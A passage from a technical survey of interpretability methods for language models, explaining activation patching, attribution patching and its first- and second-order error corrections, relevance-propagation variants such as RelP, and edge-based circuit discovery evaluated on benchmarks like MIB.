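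The output measure also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that most patching effects are linear and additive in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and log probabilities can saturate. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) found little consensus in the literature on these choices.

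If the two prompts have the same length, replacing the states of all tokens at one layer changes the output exactly as much as replacing the prompt, because all later computation depends only on those states. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up, to first order, to the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole when the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

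Activation patching takes one run per component, and the number of components grows quickly. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat each neuron at each token as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion neuron components in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a 1,024-token prompt.

### A first-order estimate of every patch

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one formula. Let M be the output measure, a the component's activation in the run that receives the patch, and a′ the replacement value from the other prompt. The estimated change in M is

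Δ̂ = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. If a′ is zero, the formula gives input×gradient with the sign reversed. Nanda estimates that patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would be about 30,000 times faster this way. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy apply the same estimate to edges in the computation graph.

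The error appears with a curved function such as M(a) = a². If the patch moves a from 1 to 3, M rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The second-order term is half the second derivative times the squared distance, ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, and adding it gives the correct 8. If the patch moves a from 3 to 1 instead, the true change is −8 and the first-order estimate is −12, which is too large in magnitude rather than too small.

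How much this matters depends on the component. On GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for individual heads and most layer outputs, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP, the small per-token network after the first attention layer. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives figures for Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters.

| Component in Pythia-410M | Median error of attribution patching |
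|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% |

Kramár and colleagues point out that patching a neuron before or after its activation function is the same intervention, because the earlier value determines the later one. Taking the gradient after the function therefore removes one nonlinearity from the estimate without changing the intervention. The effect of patching very small components can be almost perfectly linear. Zhang and Wang split GPT-2 small's residual stream into thousands of learned features at two layers, and the estimates for single features correlated with the measured effects at 0.9996 or higher.

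### Saturation, normalisation and cancellation

An attention head compares a query from the token receiving information with a key from each token supplying it. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. With the other scores fixed, each weight is an S-shaped function of its own score, flat at both ends. Suppose a token competes with one other token whose score is 0. A score of 6 gives it a weight of 0.998, and a patch that lowers the score to 0 reduces the weight to 0.5. The true change is −0.498, but the slope at 6 is so small that the first-order estimate is −0.015. The same saturation problem led to integrated gradients, and here it can make attribution patching underestimate the effect of an important query or key.

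Normalisation layers cause a different error. They rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention layer and MLP. A simplified version divides a vector of two numbers by its length, so (1, 0) stays (1, 0). If a patch replaces it with (0, 1), the first output falls from 1 to 0. The gradient of the first output is zero at (1, 0), because raising the first number raises the length by the same proportion. Attribution patching therefore estimates a change of 0 in the first output instead of −1.

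Nanda explains that the gradient is zero along the activation vector's own direction, and that in perpendicular directions it is the same as if there were no rescaling. A single head usually adds something small and nearly perpendicular to the rest, so the error is small. Replacing the whole residual stream removes the old content, and the gradient does not capture that change.

Attribution patching can miss an important component when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, even if the estimate of each is nearly right. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through its influence on later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, it is −9.9, and the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

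Some components of GPT-2 small produce such cancellation. When a patch disables a head that copies the correct name, backup heads in later layers partly take over. Activation patching then shows little change, even though the disabled head normally copies the name. Nanda notes that the linear estimate may still flag such a head. This helps find the heads involved, but the estimate still mispredicts the patch's effect.

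### Exact attention weights and blocked layers

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, makes two changes to attribution patching. One is to compute the new attention weights exactly for each query or key, then multiply the change in these weights by the gradient with respect to them. In the example above, AtP\* uses the true change of −0.498. It still uses a linear estimate for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

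The second change, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the cancelling component is in a 24-layer model and its whole indirect effect runs through one other layer, blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 10. Blocking the component's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other 22 leaves 0.1. The absolute values add up to 12.2, which the method divides by 23 rather than 24 because the component's own layer contributes nothing. The result, 0.53, is about half the true effect but five times the plain estimate, so a search is less likely to miss the component.

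Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many runs each method needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by activation patching. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that used no gradients, and AtP\* improved on it further. In one test on attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the weights.

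There is less evidence for GradDrop. Of the three neurons it recovered most clearly, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effect, as expected under the cancellation account. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation varied from prompt to prompt. For neurons in that setting, they recommend plain attribution patching.

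These tests concern the ranking of components, not the sizes of their scores. One extra run can rule out a component that was shortlisted by mistake, but a component left off by mistake would otherwise go unnoticed. Kramár and colleagues therefore add a check that patches random subsets of the components outside the shortlist. If subsets that contain a given component change the output no more than subsets without it, its effect is probably small, and the check gives an upper limit on that effect at a chosen confidence level.

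### Adding the second derivative

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed correcting the estimate with the second-order term that was missing in the a² example. With δ = a′ − a, they write the error as

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, a table showing how the slope for each number in the activation changes as each other number changes. For an activation with 768 numbers it has almost 590,000 entries, but the calculation needs only the product Hδ, which takes a second backward pass:

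1. Compute the gradient g and keep the record of how the computer calculated it.
2. Multiply g by δ to get a single number.
3. Run a backward pass from that number, which gives Hδ.
4. Multiply Hδ by δ, halve the result and add it to the first-order estimate.

For M(a) = a², g is 2a and δ is 2, so step 2 gives 4a. The derivative of 4a is 4. Multiplying that by δ gives 8, and half of 8 is the missing 4.

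Zhang and Wang argue that most of the curvature comes from the network after the component rather than from the component's own activation function. The second derivative through the whole network differed from that of the activation function by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). A correction that used only the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%.

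They tested five model families with up to 9 billion parameters. Across all attention heads, the correction reduced the median error by 72% to 90%, for example from 4.1% to 1.1% on Pythia-410M. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version divides the patch into five smaller changes and corrects each one.

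| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
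| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |

The gains for these heads vary much more than the medians suggest. On the five factual-recall tests, one step reduced the error by only 4% to 17%, and on Pythia-410M it more than doubled the error on IOI. A second derivative is also local, so the estimate can be inaccurate when the patch is large. In the attention example, the second-order estimate of the change in weight is −0.059, still far from −0.498. Five steps give −0.488.

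Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia-410M its error rose from 17.26% with 10 steps to 18.47% with 35. Part of the remaining error must come from something other than curvature, perhaps a mismatch between the patch the researchers measured and the one they estimated.

Zhang and Wang present the correction as the only practical second-order option at 8 billion parameters, where integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task. However, correcting each head separately takes more computation than finding the exact answer with activation patching, which needs only one forward pass per head, or 1,024 per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang ran activation patching on that model to measure the errors.

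The correction saves time only if all heads share one Hessian product, as the paper's appendix describes, but a shared product also includes interactions between heads. For example, if M = ab and the patches would move a and b from 1 to 2, patching a alone changes M by 1, which exactly matches the first-order estimate. A shared product adds ½ for the interaction with b, raising the estimate to an incorrect 1.5.

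The paper also offers a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the flagged components to save computation. It is unclear how this would save computation, because calculating the score already requires the correction.

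The reliability score is better used to choose which components to patch exactly. One head in GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate only to 0.404. The head's reliability score of 1.32 was high enough to flag it, and a single exact patching run would have measured its true effect. Guided-AP, a later method by Zhang, Zheng and Wang, uses a few exact measurements to correct the other estimates.

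Zhang and Wang also report that their correction beat AtP\* on Pythia-410M. For attention heads, its error was 1.0%, against 2.9% for AtP\*. However, they wrote their own version of AtP\*, and they describe GradDrop differently from Kramár and colleagues. In their description, GradDrop suppresses the gradients of components whose activation function changes region, instead of blocking each layer in turn. The comparison may therefore not apply to the original method.

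### Scores that point the wrong way

Attribution patching's estimates can even be negatively correlated with the measured effects. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (May 2026), McCann trained five copies of a two-layer transformer on sequences of brackets and replaced each of ten components with its average activation. The correlations between the estimated and measured changes in the loss were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585. For the six layers of the language model Pythia-70m, the correlation was 0.05.

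McCann's explanation is that once training has converged, gradients are too small and noisy to give a good first-order estimate. That may be right for the bracket models, which were almost always correct, so their loss on nearly every input was close to its minimum, where it is flat. But convergence alone cannot be the cause, because Kramár and colleagues found attribution patching effective on trained Pythia models, also using a log-probability measure. On a Pythia model the same size as McCann's, another group obtained correlations between 0.507 and 0.981 on the IOI task, using logit differences and activations from a second prompt.

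The difference may arise because McCann replaced whole layers with an average on ordinary text, which is a large change, and measured the loss, which can saturate. Each correlation also covered only six layers or ten components, so one or two bad estimates could change it a lot.

McCann recommends integrated gradients as the default for checking patch effects on converged models. Moving one component at a time from its average to its actual value gave correlations above 0.9995 on the bracket models and 0.98 on Pythia-70m. These high correlations follow from completeness, because only one component moves. The method took 32 gradient calculations per component, while measuring the effect directly takes one run.

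### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Another group of repairs gives up the true gradient. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015 as a backward pass that distributes a fixed total. It starts with the target score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. If input i contributes zᵢⱼ (its value times the connecting weight) to unit j, it receives the relevance

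Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The shares at each unit add to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance, as long as there are no biases. For y = ReLU(2a − b) with a = 3 and b = 1, the contributions are 6 and −1, and the output is 5. Input a receives (6/5) × 5 = 6 and b receives −1. For linear layers and ReLUs without biases, the basic rule always gives the same scores as input×gradient, as it does here. A common variant adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent very large shares when the contributions nearly cancel.

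Transformers also multiply activations together, so the input×gradient scores no longer add up to the output. For the product ab with a = 2 and b = 3, each input scores 6, so the scores total 12, twice the output. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) has separate rules for the operations in an attention layer.

| Operation | AttnLRP rule |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | Divide the relevance in proportion to the contributions, with a small constant in the denominator |
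| Product, such as attention weight times value | Give half of the relevance to each factor |
| Softmax | Rᵢ = xᵢ(Qᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Qⱼ) |

The product rule gives 3 to each factor of ab, as integrated gradients does from a reference of zero. In the softmax rule, xᵢ is a match score, sᵢ is its attention weight and Qᵢ is the relevance of that weight. This rule is input×gradient in another form, and it does not preserve total relevance. If two scores are both 1, their weights are both 0.5. With a relevance of 2 on each weight, each score receives 1 × (2 − 0.5 × 4) = 0, so the total falls from 4 to 0.

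The rules also make the method specific to an architecture. Nishankar and colleagues could apply AttnLRP to only one of the seven vision transformers in their image benchmark.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, brought such rules into attribution patching. Layer-wise relevance propagation writes each relevance as the activation a times a coefficient ρ, which takes the place of the gradient. RelP multiplies that coefficient by the change in the activation:

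score = (a′ − a) · ρ

Like attribution patching, the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but its backward pass differs from the ordinary one in up to three places.

- In normalisation layers, RelP treats the divisor as a constant. Nanda had suggested the same change.
- GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, multiply their input x by a factor that depends on x. RelP treats that factor as a constant.
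- In layers that multiply two activations together, RelP halves the gradient of the product.

The experiments used the ordinary gradient for linear layers and attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made 100 pairs of IOI prompts, measured the logit difference, and compared each estimate with activation patching. The table gives the correlations for five of the eight models, with plain attribution patching first and RelP second.

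| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where plain gradients were already very accurate. The largest gains were for MLP outputs. Plain gradients are inaccurate for the first MLP in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large. Because a few large effects can dominate a correlation, this layer may account for much of the difference in those two models.

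On Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, RelP improved all three correlations, but none exceeded 0.622. The smaller Qwen2-0.5B reached at least 0.922 with the same rules, so the design of the model family is probably not the main cause of the low correlations. Even a correlation of 0.99 does not show that RelP estimates the sizes of the effects correctly.

The GPT-2 and Pythia models have no layers that multiply two activations outside attention, so the improvement in these models comes from the changes to normalisation and activation functions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test these two changes separately. It would have been useful to compare RelP with a version of attribution patching whose only change is to hold the normalisation divisor constant.

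### When a changed gradient predicts better

RelP may succeed because a patch is a large change in activation. The gradient gives the slope at the starting point, and a rule with a different slope can be closer to the average slope over the whole change. The conservation of total relevance cannot explain RelP's success. Relevance adds up to the target score when the coefficients multiply the activations themselves, but RelP multiplies them by changes in activation, and those products have no fixed sum.

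In the normalisation example, the gradient misses the fall in the first output when (0, 1) replaces (1, 0). Holding the divisor constant at 1 gives the exact changes, −1 for the first output and +1 for the second, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length. Kramár and colleagues expect activations from two prompts to have similar lengths on average, even when they point in different directions, which suits a constant divisor. However, if (2, 0) replaces (1, 0), normalisation removes the difference and the output does not change. The gradient predicts this correctly, but the constant divisor predicts a change of +1 in the first output.

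The halving rule has a similar range. If the same activation a feeds both factors of a product, the output is a², and the rule uses a slope of a instead of the derivative, 2a.

| Patch | True change | Gradient estimate | Halved estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a from 3 to 0 | −9 | −18 | −9 |
| a from 3 to 1 | −8 | −12 | −6 |
| a from 1 to 3 | +8 | +4 | +2 |

For a positive a, halving makes the estimate more accurate when the patch removes more than half of the activation and less accurate otherwise. If the factors come from different components and the patch changes only one factor, the ordinary gradient is exact and the halved estimate is half the true effect.

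Holding constant the factor that multiplies x in GELU or SiLU replaces the function's slope at x with the slope of the straight line from the origin to the function's value at x. The result is exact if the patch sets x to zero. If SiLU's input goes from −4 to 4, its output rises by 4.0. The gradient predicts a change of −0.42, while the constant factor predicts +0.14, which has the right sign but is far too small.

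GIM, a method by Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2026), changes the backward pass through softmax. According to Zhang and Wang, it removes a term for self-repair, an effect that makes ordinary gradients underestimate the importance of some components. Suppose two tokens supply the same information to an attention head. Lowering one token's score moves its weight to the other and leaves the head's output unchanged, so the gradient for each score is correctly zero, even though the head needs at least one of the tokens. Removing the self-repair term gives both tokens credit, which helps predict the effect of removing both but makes predictions about patching only one less accurate.

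This could explain why GIM had larger errors than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when Zhang and Wang measured the five heads with the largest individual effects. In their separate test on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. The changed rule may therefore improve the estimates for typical heads but worsen them for the most important ones. They also note that GIM is designed to find faithful sets of computation edges rather than to predict the effects of single patches.

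RelP's correlations also apply to swapping two names in a short sentence. Replacing a large activation with zero or an average tests the normalisation rule differently, because an average over many varied activations usually has a smaller norm than any one of them. The divisor then changes, and holding it constant may no longer be an improvement.

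## From scored edges to circuits in language models

Attribution patching scores the components of a language model, but a list of important components does not show how they work together. Researchers therefore score the connections, or edges, between components and keep the highest-scoring ones as a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. They can then test the circuit by corrupting the rest of the network. The test result depends only on which edges were kept, so gradient scores can lead to a good circuit even when they poorly estimate the effects of single patches.

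### Scoring an edge

Every attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to a component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier ones. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, treat each term in this sum as an edge from a sender to a receiver, which gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges. Patching an edge changes the sender's output only for that receiver.

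Syed and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the attribution patching estimate to every edge at once:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂M/∂xᵥ

Here zᵤ is the sender's output on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, xᵥ is the receiver's input, and M is the output measure. Because xᵥ is a plain sum, a change in one term changes xᵥ by the same amount, so one gradient per receiver is enough for all the edges that lead to it.

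Suppose corrupting the prompt lowers a sender's output from 4 to 1, and the gradients at its two receivers are 0.5 and −0.4. The edge scores are −1.5 and +1.2. Ordinary attribution patching would give the sender only their sum, −0.3, which hides both effects.

EAP's estimates can be rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and overstated the effects by about a factor of two. Yet on two of three tasks, EAP was better at recovering circuits that researchers had worked out by hand than ACDC, a slower method that removes edges one after another by activation patching. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are imperfect. They suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on what remains.

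### From a ranking to a tested circuit

In the indirect-object task (IOI) described above, John and Mary go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should predict "Mary". The output measure is again the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Hanna and colleagues corrupt the prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. They then build and test a circuit in five steps.

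1. Score every edge on many pairs of prompts.
2. Choose n edges by the absolute size of their scores. Syed and colleagues take the top n, while Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search, which gave more faithful circuits.
3. Drop any component that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.
4. Run the model on the clean prompt, but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt.
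5. Compare the output with that of the full model.

The comparison gives the circuit's faithfulness:

f = (m − b′)/(b − b′)

where m is the circuit's result, b is the full model's result on the clean prompt and b′ is its result on the corrupted one. If the full model prefers "Mary" by 3.0 on the clean prompt and by 0.2 on the corrupted one, a circuit that prefers "Mary" by 2.58 has a faithfulness of 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges.

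Selecting edges by their absolute scores keeps those that push the model towards "John". Leaving them out would raise the circuit's result, but the circuit would omit part of what the model does.

### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

EAP takes its gradient at the clean prompt, so it misses edges whose effect has saturated there. Hanna and colleagues adapted integrated gradients to this problem. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the receiver's gradient over m blends of the two prompts:

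score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M/∂xᵥ, computed at the input e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)

Here e and e′ are the lists of numbers that represent the clean and corrupted prompts at the model's input. A blend of the lists for "John" and "Sally" does not represent a word, but the model can process it. Five steps were enough in the reported tests.

Blending also allows the output to be scored with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution over next words has moved from the original. The divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean prompt, so every gradient there is zero and EAP cannot rank the edges. The gradients are usually not zero at the blended prompts.

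Unlike integrated gradients on pixels, the method does not satisfy completeness exactly. A pixel moves in a straight line from the reference to the input, but a component inside the network generally does not move in a straight line when the network's input does. Multiplying the component's total change by an average gradient therefore only approximates its share.

Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods with activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small.

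| Task | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|
| IOI | EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6, while activation patching soon passed 0.8 |
| Pronoun for a profession | EAP and EAP-IG passed 0.8 but trailed activation patching up to 500 edges |
| End year later than start year | EAP-IG led EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Country of a capital | EAP-IG led EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
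| Subject–verb agreement | EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges |
| Category of a noun | With 2,000 edges, EAP was halfway to full faithfulness, while EAP-IG with KL divergence reached it |

On subject–verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low, even though the model needs that edge. It also selected many heads with no incoming edges. Removing these heads left its circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty. A circuit can therefore share most of its components with a good one and still fail because it lacks one edge.

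EAP-IG improves on EAP even though its estimates aren't better by every measure. Its scores correlated more strongly with the measured effects on every task, with correlations always above 0.8, but its errors were not consistently smaller. Its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with activation patching than EAP's did. It agreed better only within roughly the first 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

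### A common benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides fixed tasks and prompt pairs for comparing such methods. The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each model is tested only on tasks it can perform well enough to study. GPT-2 small, for example, is not tested on the colour questions because it answers 6% of them correctly, which leaves no successful behaviour to explain.

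Instead of judging one circuit, the benchmark measures faithfulness f at ten sizes k, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high when circuits produce the behaviour strongly. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is low when circuits produce it as strongly as the full model does. The table gives the CMD for some of the methods.

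| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP with average activations as replacement | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

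Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG does best on average. On the CMD, it beat EAP in four of the eleven combinations of task and model, tied in four and lost in three. Without one of those combinations, IOI on Qwen-2.5, the average CMD would slightly favour EAP.

Scores that used average activations did worse than scores that used the second prompt, probably because the test also uses the second prompt. Di Mauro and colleagues found the same for graphs, where a ranking usually did better under the kind of removal it was built for. Circuits made of whole components did badly, in part because including a component means including all its outgoing edges.

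Activation patching measures the exact effect of each edge, but it did far worse than EAP on Qwen-2.5 and worse than random scores on a model that the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit. This may be partly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. It also measures each edge with all the others intact, which can poorly predict the effect of removing thousands at once.

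### Two flaws in the area measure

Arora and colleagues point out two problems with the CPR. First, a logit difference has no upper limit, so a circuit that omits the edges favouring "John" can give "Mary" a larger lead over "John" than the full model does, which makes its faithfulness exceed 1. High faithfulness at some circuit sizes can then offset low faithfulness at others. Second, the area gives little weight to small circuits, because sizes from 0.1% to 10% cover only a tenth of the axis.

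Suppose method A finds circuits with a faithfulness of 1 at every size. Method B's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 with up to 10% of the edges, 3 with 20% or 50%, and 1 with all of them. CPR ranks B higher, at about 2.05 compared with 1.0 for A, although A is better for anyone who wants a small circuit that behaves like the model. CMD, for which lower is better, sensibly ranks A first, with 0 compared with 1.35 for B.

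*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes the CMD as well, arguing that a method that correctly identifies a strongly negative component will put it in a small circuit, where it lowers faithfulness and worsens the CMD. The choice of measure can therefore change which method looks best. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP, the modified backward pass described above, had the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second-best on the other two.

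### Learning the order of the edges

Arora and colleagues reported in September 2026 that Matryoshka Attribution averaged 5.6 on this benchmark's public leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method beat the runner-up on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

Matryoshka learns a single ordering of the edges that has to work at every circuit size, so each smaller circuit is contained in the next larger one. A gradient scores an edge while all the others are intact, and integrated gradients scores it while all the edges change together. Matryoshka instead tests each edge repeatedly with different selections of the others, so the edge's score can reflect what the circuit already contains.

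Take three edges whose values are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, with the output

M = min(1, a + 0.9b) + 0.4c

Edges a and b carry nearly the same information, so b adds nothing when a is already present. The gradients at the clean prompt are 0, 0 and 0.4. Integrated gradients gives 0.53, 0.47 and 0.4.

| Order of the edges | Output with one edge | Output with two | Output with three |
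|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: c, then a or b | 0.4 | 1.4 or 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients: a, b, c | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Best nested order: a, c, b | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Training can find the last order because a two-edge circuit does better with c than with b. Arora and colleagues prove that, on average, one step of simple gradient descent gives a version of the integrated gradients scores. The difference comes from the later steps.

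The CPR is roughly an average of faithfulness over circuit sizes, so a score of 5.6 means that these circuits favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the full model did. They are therefore not faithful copies of the model. Matryoshka's training rewarded finding edges that support an answer and leaving out those that oppose it, and the method is very good at this.

Arora and colleagues also propose a measure, compactness, that gives small circuits more weight and counts how often a circuit still favors the right answer. On this measure, Matryoshka beat integrated gradients or came close, depending on which components the researchers scored. It could beat integrated gradients by training more on small circuits, but this lowered its CPR.

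### One circuit per task?

Researchers usually average scores over many prompts and speak of "the circuit" for a task. That makes sense if the model uses the same parts on each prompt and different parts for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both assumptions in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

The researchers scored components with EAP-IG and RelP on 1,000 prompts per task and kept the top 10% for each prompt. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They did this once with whole heads and MLPs and once with individual neurons. To measure specificity, they set a circuit to zero and compared the drop in accuracy on its own task with the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

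| Parts and method | Share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but barely specific to their tasks, while neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. The main reason seems to be that the same MLPs serve almost every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. Removing a task's circuit usually did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and type, so these components do matter.

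Addition and IOI were exceptions. Removing the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For IOI, removing the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy.

Changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks shared 56%. When EAP-IG gives similar circuits for two tasks, the similarity may therefore come partly from the method. Similar circuits also need not be interchangeable. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit for noun categories had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital–country task, but the capital–country circuit reached only 0.2 on noun categories.

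It is also unclear what counts as one task. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scored the more than 79,000 edges of Gemma-2-2B separately for 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in the number of digits in each number. Sun then linked kinds whose edge rankings correlated at 0.6 or more, which produced about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%. A single circuit for addition would average over these differences.

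### Gradients shared across paraphrases

In *Beyond Patching* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that circuits vary partly because every EAP score depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. To address this, they propose a spectral method that ranks components without a corrupted prompt.

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 examples, compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the paraphrases.
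2. For the attention heads in each layer, and separately for the MLP, find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size across examples. (The technique is singular value decomposition.)
3. Score each component by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, times how closely the layer's gradients agree across examples.

On GPT-2 small, the method did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG across six tasks, and better on four of them when only the ten highest-ranked heads were counted. On IOI, the top ten heads from both the method and EAP-IG all belonged to the 26-head circuit that researchers had found by hand. Ranking components by the size of the same gradients did little better than chance, so the search for shared directions contributes to the method's performance.

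These results show that the ranking is competitive, but not that it is more consistent. Showing that the method solves the consistency problem would require comparing how much its rankings and EAP's change with the wording, ideally after averaging EAP over the same paraphrases. The experiments also cover only GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, both far smaller than the models in Li and Subramani's study.

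The method maps the overlap between tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared directions across twelve tasks and found nine heads in the first three layers that supported all of them, and more specialised heads in the last five layers. Six of the seven heads they classed as specific to IOI were in the hand-made circuit. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that tasks share many components, and suggests that some heads are specific to one task even when the circuit as a whole is not.

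### Attribution graphs

Another approach changes the model so that its edges become linear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to imitate their outputs using a large set of features. Only a few features are active on any prompt, and many correspond to recognisable concepts, such as topics or grammatical roles.

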